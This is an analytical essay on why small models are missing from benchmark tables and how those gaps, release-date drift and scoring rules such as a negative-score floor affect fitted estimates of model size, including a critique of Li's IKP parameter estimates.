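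This is good evidence that a blank cell doesn't imply a low score, but it is weaker evidence for the tiniest models. Every model in the study had to support tool calls, which rules out the weakest ones, and none had fewer than 600 million parameters. SmolLM2-135M scores 1.4% on GSM8K, so it would almost certainly score near zero on MATH-500, which is much harder. GPQA Diamond also differs, because many models with several billion parameters still score near chance on it.

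### Gaps in independent tables

Small models are also missing from independent tables, where the developer's wish to look good can't be the direct cause. Staff at Epoch AI have said that they tend to prioritize frontier models and that their coverage of smaller ones is "spottier" as a result. Their readers ask about the leading models, so Epoch AI would make the same choice even if small models scored well.

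A small model may also be missing because no company offers it through an API that testers can query. Artificial Analysis currently shows no score for Gemma 3 270M on its main index and gives the reason as "No publicly available API". Anyone can download the model and run it, but this takes more work than querying a service that is already running. The nine tests in the current index include long programming and office tasks, on which a model of this size would probably score zero anyway. Here too, the missing score coincides with a probable near-chance score, but that is not the stated reason for its absence.

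Most cells in any large benchmark table are blank. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. That makes about 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs, so even if every result belonged to a different pair, fewer than 3% would have a score. It would be implausible to treat the rest as low scores that developers withheld. For 98.2% of the pairs in the collection, the scores came from a single party, so a reader can seldom check a developer's numbers against anyone else's. They say that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which creates gaps that are very hard to define.

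With so many blanks, it is more useful to ask whether small or weak models have more of them than other models of the same age on the same tests. Li's list of missing models doesn't show whether they do, because it has no comparison group.

### The file-drawer comparison

Other sciences have long dealt with unpublished results, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the file drawer problem in 1979. In the worst case he described, journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95%, which found no effect, stay in researchers' drawers.

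Rosenthal also proposed a way to judge how serious the problem could be. Suppose that k published studies have standardized results Z₁ to Z_k, where a single study needs a Z of about 1.645 to be significant at the 5% level. The number of unpublished studies with an average result of zero that would cancel the combined finding is

X = (Z₁ + … + Z_k)² / 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is the square of 1.645. For ten studies with a Z of 2 each, X is 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138. If it is implausible that 138 such studies are lying in drawers, the finding is probably safe.

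Benchmark tables are similarly biased if developers withhold low scores after seeing them, because a reader who averages the published scores gets too high a figure.

But the formula doesn't carry over to missing near-chance scores from tiny models. An unpublished null result is evidence against the effect that the published studies claim, whereas a chance-level score from a model with 135 million parameters is evidence that scores rise with size. In the eight-model example, restoring the two missing low scores made the line steeper. Only chance-level scores from large models would weaken the relation, and those are the omissions that critics of selective reporting usually worry about.

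Rosenthal's file drawer problem concerns finished studies that were never published, whereas many missing benchmark scores may never have been measured. Outsiders cannot see a psychologist's unpublished results, and repeating an old experiment requires new participants, which alone may change the result. An open-weight model stays the same, so anyone can run the missing test years later. Models that companies train but never release are closer to Rosenthal's case, because outsiders cannot test them.

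### What would settle the matter

Release dates are the easiest thing to check first. A researcher could list the release dates of the 93 models in Li's calibration and of each benchmark, then set aside every pair in which the benchmark came later. Li reports that many of the missing models are older mid-sized ones, so this might remove a large part of the gap before motives for omitting scores need to be considered.

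Rerunning the tests on the remaining pairs would show how many of the missing scores are near chance. Hugging Face has already done some of this work. It evaluated more than 11,000 models on its now-archived leaderboard, and the later version included both GPQA and MMLU-Pro. New runs would need the same prompts and answer format for every model. Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organization had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

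Reruns can also provide indirect evidence of withholding. A researcher can take two groups of models alike in size, age and scores on other tests, one with a published score and one without, and run the test again on both. If developers decide whether to publish before testing, the two groups should do about equally well. If they withhold bad results after seeing them, the unpublished group should do worse. This works best on tests where the models score somewhat above chance, because models that only guess differ only by luck, and a low first score would not carry over to the rerun.

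A near-chance rerun for SmolLM2-135M, however, can't show whether Hugging Face saw such a score and left it out or never ran the test. Only the developer's test logs can show that, and developers don't normally publish them. For future models, developers could answer the question with a short note in the model card. A hobbyist who trained a version of SmolLM2-135M on children's stories wrote in its model card, *SmolLM2 135M tinystories*, that scores on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU were missing not because they were poor but because "they were never run for this checkpoint".

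## How much the missing scores change real estimates

The most direct test would be to fit a line to the vendor-published scores on a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, then add the missing models and refit. Nobody has published this comparison. The existing evidence suggests that missing small models matter less than the age of the sampled models and the rule for scoring them.

### Li's comparison

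Li collected vendor-published scores on four benchmarks from model cards, technical reports and blog posts, excluding scores obtained with web search or other tools. For each benchmark, Li fitted a line to score against log size, then did the same with IKP scores for the same models. Li then added release date in a further fit to measure how much scores rise each month among models of equal size.

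| Test | Models | R² against log size | IKP's R² on the same models | Change per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | 0.991 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | 0.886 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | 0.900 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | 0.903 | +1.99 points |
| IKP, all models | 93 | 0.910 | – | +0.09 points |

IKP scores track model size more closely than any of the four benchmarks do, and the gap with GPQA Diamond is too large to be due to chance. With 30 models, the rough 95% range for R² is 0.24 to 0.74 for GPQA and 0.80 to 0.95 for IKP. SimpleQA's R² is much less certain than IKP's because it comes from only ten models, which gives a range of 0.64 to 0.98.

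GPQA's weak fit must have some main cause other than the shortage of small models in vendors' tables. R² falls when a sample covers a narrower range of sizes, but a narrow range would have lowered IKP's R² as well. On the matched subset of 30 GPQA models, IKP's R² is 0.903, almost the same as on all 93 models.

The range of model sizes still affects the gap between the two benchmarks' R² values, because GPQA's R² has more room to rise. Doubling the variance of the log sizes, with the same slopes and scatter, would raise GPQA's R² from 0.52 to 0.68 but IKP's only from 0.90 to 0.95.

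IKP's 0.991 on the ten SimpleQA models shows why fits to small subsets need caution. If those ten cover as wide a range of sizes as the full 93, their IKP scores must lie about 1.5 points from the line, compared with about 5 points for the full set. These ten happen to fit the line unusually well, which probably raises SimpleQA's 0.904 too.

### A sample selected on one of the two tests

A matched subset is a poor control for selection. The comparison includes these 30 models because they have published GPQA scores. If developers published those scores partly because they were good, the sample depends on GPQA results. It can't depend on IKP results in the same way, because most of the developers decided what to publish before IKP existed.

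In the eight-model example, leaving out the two low scores cut the slope from 15 to 11.1 and R² from 0.74 to 0.66. If the same eight models had taken a second test with the same true line but unrelated scatter, the six remaining models would on average still show a slope of 15 on that test, with an R² of about 0.72. The two tests would look different, despite being equally good, because models were dropped based on their scores on only the first.

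That gap is only 0.06, though, and the gap between IKP and GPQA is 0.38, so selection would have to be far more severe than in the example to explain Li's result. Google also published a GPQA score of 19.2% for Gemma 3 1B, which makes severe selection less likely, at least by Google.

### Progress over time

Release date explains GPQA's weak fit better than the missing scores do. At a fixed size, GPQA scores rose by about two points a month, so a 33-billion-parameter model would score about 24 points higher than one released a year earlier. A fit against size alone treats this gain as scatter.

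A rough calculation shows that drift in scores over time could account for nearly all the scatter in Li's GPQA fit. If release dates were spread evenly across two years, a drift of 1.99 points a month would produce scatter with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. In IKP's full sample, differences in model size produce variation of about 15 points. If size produced the same variation on GPQA and drift were the only source of scatter, R² would be about 0.55, close to the 0.52 that Li found.

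The other benchmarks fit this pattern. Drift rises and R² falls at each step from SimpleQA to MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. With four benchmarks, a perfect match in order would happen by chance one time in 24. The number of missing models tracks R² less closely, since SimpleQA has the most missing (83 of the 93) and the highest R².

Drift is also a serious problem for estimating model size from GPQA scores. If GPQA rose by 16 points per tenfold increase in size, as IKP does, a year's gain of 24 points would look like a 32-fold increase in parameters.

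Newer models also tend to be larger, so a fit against size alone attributes some of the progress over time to size. Suppose that models ten times as large are on average four months newer. GPQA's slope would then include about 8 points of drift per tenfold increase in size, and IKP's would include less than half a point. The drift steepens GPQA's line and can also raise its R², so it can make a benchmark look like a better measure of size as well as a worse one.

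Li goes a little far in describing GPQA's drift as exactly what the densing law predicts, because the match depends on how steeply scores rise with model size. If the size needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months, the monthly gain should be 0.086 times the slope, meaning the points gained per tenfold increase in size. GPQA's gain of 1.99 points matches the law only if its slope is 23, and MMLU's 0.58 only if its slope is about 7. Both slopes are plausible.

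Training on the task probably causes part of the drift, as it did in the experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Reasoning modes probably cause another part, though they matter less on IKP, where turning on thinking changed scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs.

Withheld scores are unlikely to have created the drift of 1.99 points a month. If developers hid the low scores of older models, the older models left in the table would be unusually good, and the estimate would be too low. The estimate could be too high only if developers had become more inclined to hide low scores over time.

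### Putting the missing models back

The missing models could move a GPQA fit in either direction, depending on which ones they are. Li mentions both tiny models and older mid-sized ones, and the two groups have opposite effects on R² and on size estimates.

In a constructed example, 30 published models have an average score of 60% and an average size of 63 billion parameters (on a logarithmic scale). Their sizes have a standard deviation of 0.7 log10 units, and the fit has a slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in size and an R² of 0.52. A researcher then adds 20 missing models, which could be small models that average 2 billion parameters and score about 25%, or older models that average 32 billion parameters and score about 30%. In either case, the added models' sizes have a standard deviation of 0.4 log10 units. Scores vary by 3 points among the small models and 5 among the older ones,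 and are unrelated to size within each group.

| Sample | Slope | R² | Size at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 published models | 16.0 | 0.52 | 4.7 trillion |
| With 20 small models added | 19.3 | 0.75 | 3.0 trillion |
| With 20 older mid-sized models added | 18.1 | 0.33 | 10 trillion |

The small models fall roughly on the existing line, extended to the left. The older models score far below newer ones of similar size, so they add scatter in the middle and lower the whole line. Including release date in the fit would remove most of the older models' effect. It would do little about missing small models, but in this example their absence changes the size estimate by a factor of only 1.6.

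IKP gives a rough check on real data. Li's fit to only the 41 mixture-of-experts models excludes all 52 dense models, which include most of the small ones. Excluding them lowers R² from 0.910 to 0.667 but raises the estimate for GPT-5.5 only from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters. In this case, the drop in R² greatly overstates how much the small models affect the estimate.

This check may understate the effect of missing small models, because IKP's tiers keep its curve nearly straight and Li dropped models by type rather than score. Losing the small models could matter more on a test whose curve has a flat stretch near chance.

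### The floor under IKP's hard tiers

A dispute over IKP's scoring shows how strongly small models' scores can affect a fitted line's estimates for large models, even when no scores are missing. In the first version of the test, a wrong answer subtracted a point and a refusal subtracted nothing, so a small model that guessed at obscure facts could score far below zero on the hard tiers. Li's code replaced any negative tier score with zero, although the paper said it did not. Sturb and LawrenceC discovered the mismatch.

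Two models from the current results show what the floor does. For simplicity, suppose that Gemma 3 4B never refuses, that DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses half of the questions it misses, and that there are no half points. On the sixth tier, Gemma gets 3% right and 97% wrong, for a score of −94%, which the floor raises to zero.

| Scoring rule | Gemma 3 4B | DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) | Slope between them |
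|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 33% | 77% | 17 |
| One-point penalty with a floor | 22% | 69% | 18 |
| One-point penalty without a floor | −34% | 66% | 38 |

The floor raises DeepSeek's score by 3 points and Gemma's by 56. This halves the slope of the fitted line, which increases the size estimates for models that score above the fitted range. If a model beats DeepSeek by 10 points, its estimated size is 1.8 times DeepSeek's with the steeper line and 3.6 times with the flatter one.

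In the real fit, removing the floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion. (The first version's headline figure was 9.7 trillion, from GPT-5.5 with thinking turned on.) When Sturb and LawrenceC also removed the 131 questions they had flagged, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They cautioned that they were quite unsure of the model's true size.

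Li replied on the forum LessWrong, under the user name bojieli gmail com, and accepted the criticism. Coding agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them before release. Li reported choosing the scoring settings to maximize R² on open-weight models, although a half-point penalty with the floor gave a slightly higher R² than the paper's one-point penalty. Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, the floor and whether the fit used only mixture-of-experts models. Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the paper should have given a range.

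The table compares the fits to all open-weight models in Li's reply with those in the revised paper. The first version used 89 models and the revision uses 93.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor | First version: R² | First version: GPT-5.5 | Revised version: R² | Revised version: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| Half a point | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 0.935 | 4.6 trillion |
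| Half a point | no | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| One point | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| One point | no | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |

The line fits models of known size better with the floor, although the estimates without a floor follow the rule described in the paper. In the revised data with a one-point penalty, the 90% range extends a factor of 2.7 in each direction with the floor and 5.4 without it.

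Individual models don't clearly show which version is more accurate either. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion parameters. The first version estimated 3.1 trillion, and the corrections by Sturb and LawrenceC gave 0.68 trillion, which is closer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the first version estimated 9 billion and the corrected one 8 billion, so the choice made little difference at that size.

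Choosing the rule with the highest R² doesn't work well, because rules with similar R² can give very different estimates. With a quarter-point penalty, the revised fit's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.1 trillion parameters with the floor (R² 0.936) and 3.0 trillion without it (R² 0.931). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a landmark model whose estimates are inflated anyway, the estimate is 7.3 trillion with no penalty (R² 0.910) and 34.5 trillion with a two-point penalty and the floor (R² 0.920).

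Li's revision drops the penalty, so no tier score can be negative. The floor therefore has no effect, and there is one fewer setting to adjust. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

This default is sensible, but it affects the estimates. Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can only raise a model's score. Scored that way, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters, and the more cautious Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a one-point penalty and the floor, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion.

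The floor also can't explain why the estimate without a penalty fell from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion between versions. Removing the ambiguous questions made little difference. The choice of calibration models may explain more of the drop, since putting back the seven open-weight models that Li appears to have excluded would raise the current estimate to roughly 8 trillion.

The floor mostly changed the scores of models that were probably hundreds or thousands of times smaller than GPT-5.5, yet it changed the GPT-5.5 estimate by a factor of 4.6 in the first version and 3.3 in the revision. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran into the same problem in the Delphi forecasts, where tiny differences between near-zero scores greatly changed the prediction for the largest model.

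Without small models, a benchmark table has no scores to constrain the lower end of a fitted line, so the result depends on what the researcher assumes about the shape of the curve and the chance level. Adding real scores helps only if the scoring rule gives sensible results for weak models. For example, Gemma 3 270M scores 5.5% on MMLU-Pro, which is below chance and would pull the left end of the line down.

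### A test for selective reporting

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers tune their models for particular benchmarks or report only flattering results. They divided 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine for which at least one of eight large developers had published a score and ten for which none had. If developers were doing either, models should look more capable on the nine with published scores.

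They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups of benchmarks and repeated the comparison with different benchmarks as the fixed reference point. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. That is about two and a half months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models. For the Llama families, it is also the gain expected from using between 1.8 and 2.7 times as much training compute, so the difference would matter if it were real.

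To test whether chance could explain the difference, they randomly divided the benchmarks 100 times for each reference benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so a gap this large would not be unusual under a random division. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

The result provides little information about missing small models. The test compares a model's results on one group of benchmarks with the same model's results on another, so it leaves out any model with no published scores. It also covers none of the four benchmarks in Li's comparison, because MMLU and GPQA Diamond came out before 2024, and MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA are not among the study's 38 benchmarks.

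Even for large models, the test is a weak check on withheld scores. Epoch AI runs three of the nine benchmarks that developers report (FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition), so a poor result on one of these would be in the data even if the developer didn't publish it. A significant difference would therefore have been evidence of tuning at least as much as of selective reporting.

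### When the largest models drop out

Removing models from the top of the range can change a result just as much. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. One asks what a speaker means by "Drop the lore man", which could be a request to tell the backstory or to leave it out. Human experts marked each answer from 0 to 2.

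Fourteen of the 17 models were open-weight, with roughly 3 to 671 billion parameters. The developers of the other three, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, don't disclose the models' sizes, so the researchers assigned estimates. Across all the models, the correlation between size and average score was 0.56 (p = 0.019). When the researchers removed the three proprietary models, size did not correlate significantly with any measure of answer quality at the 5% level.

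Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern depends on including those three models and on the sizes they assigned to them. The three scored highest, between 60% and 72%, while the best open-weight model scored 51%. Assuming that the best models are also very large builds part of the correlation into the data.

The result for the 14 open-weight models is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Even if the true correlation were 0.56, the correlation in a sample of this size would fall below that threshold almost half the time.

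Two of the 14 were also base models. DeepSeek V3 Base scored 2.7%, although it has the same 671 billion parameters as DeepSeek V3, which scored 40.5%, and DeepSeek R1, which scored 49.1%. A near-zero score from one of the largest models in the sample considerably weakens the correlation with size. DeepSeek V3 Base scored low because it had not been trained in how to answer, so a fit meant to measure the effect of size should either leave out the base models or account for the difference in training.
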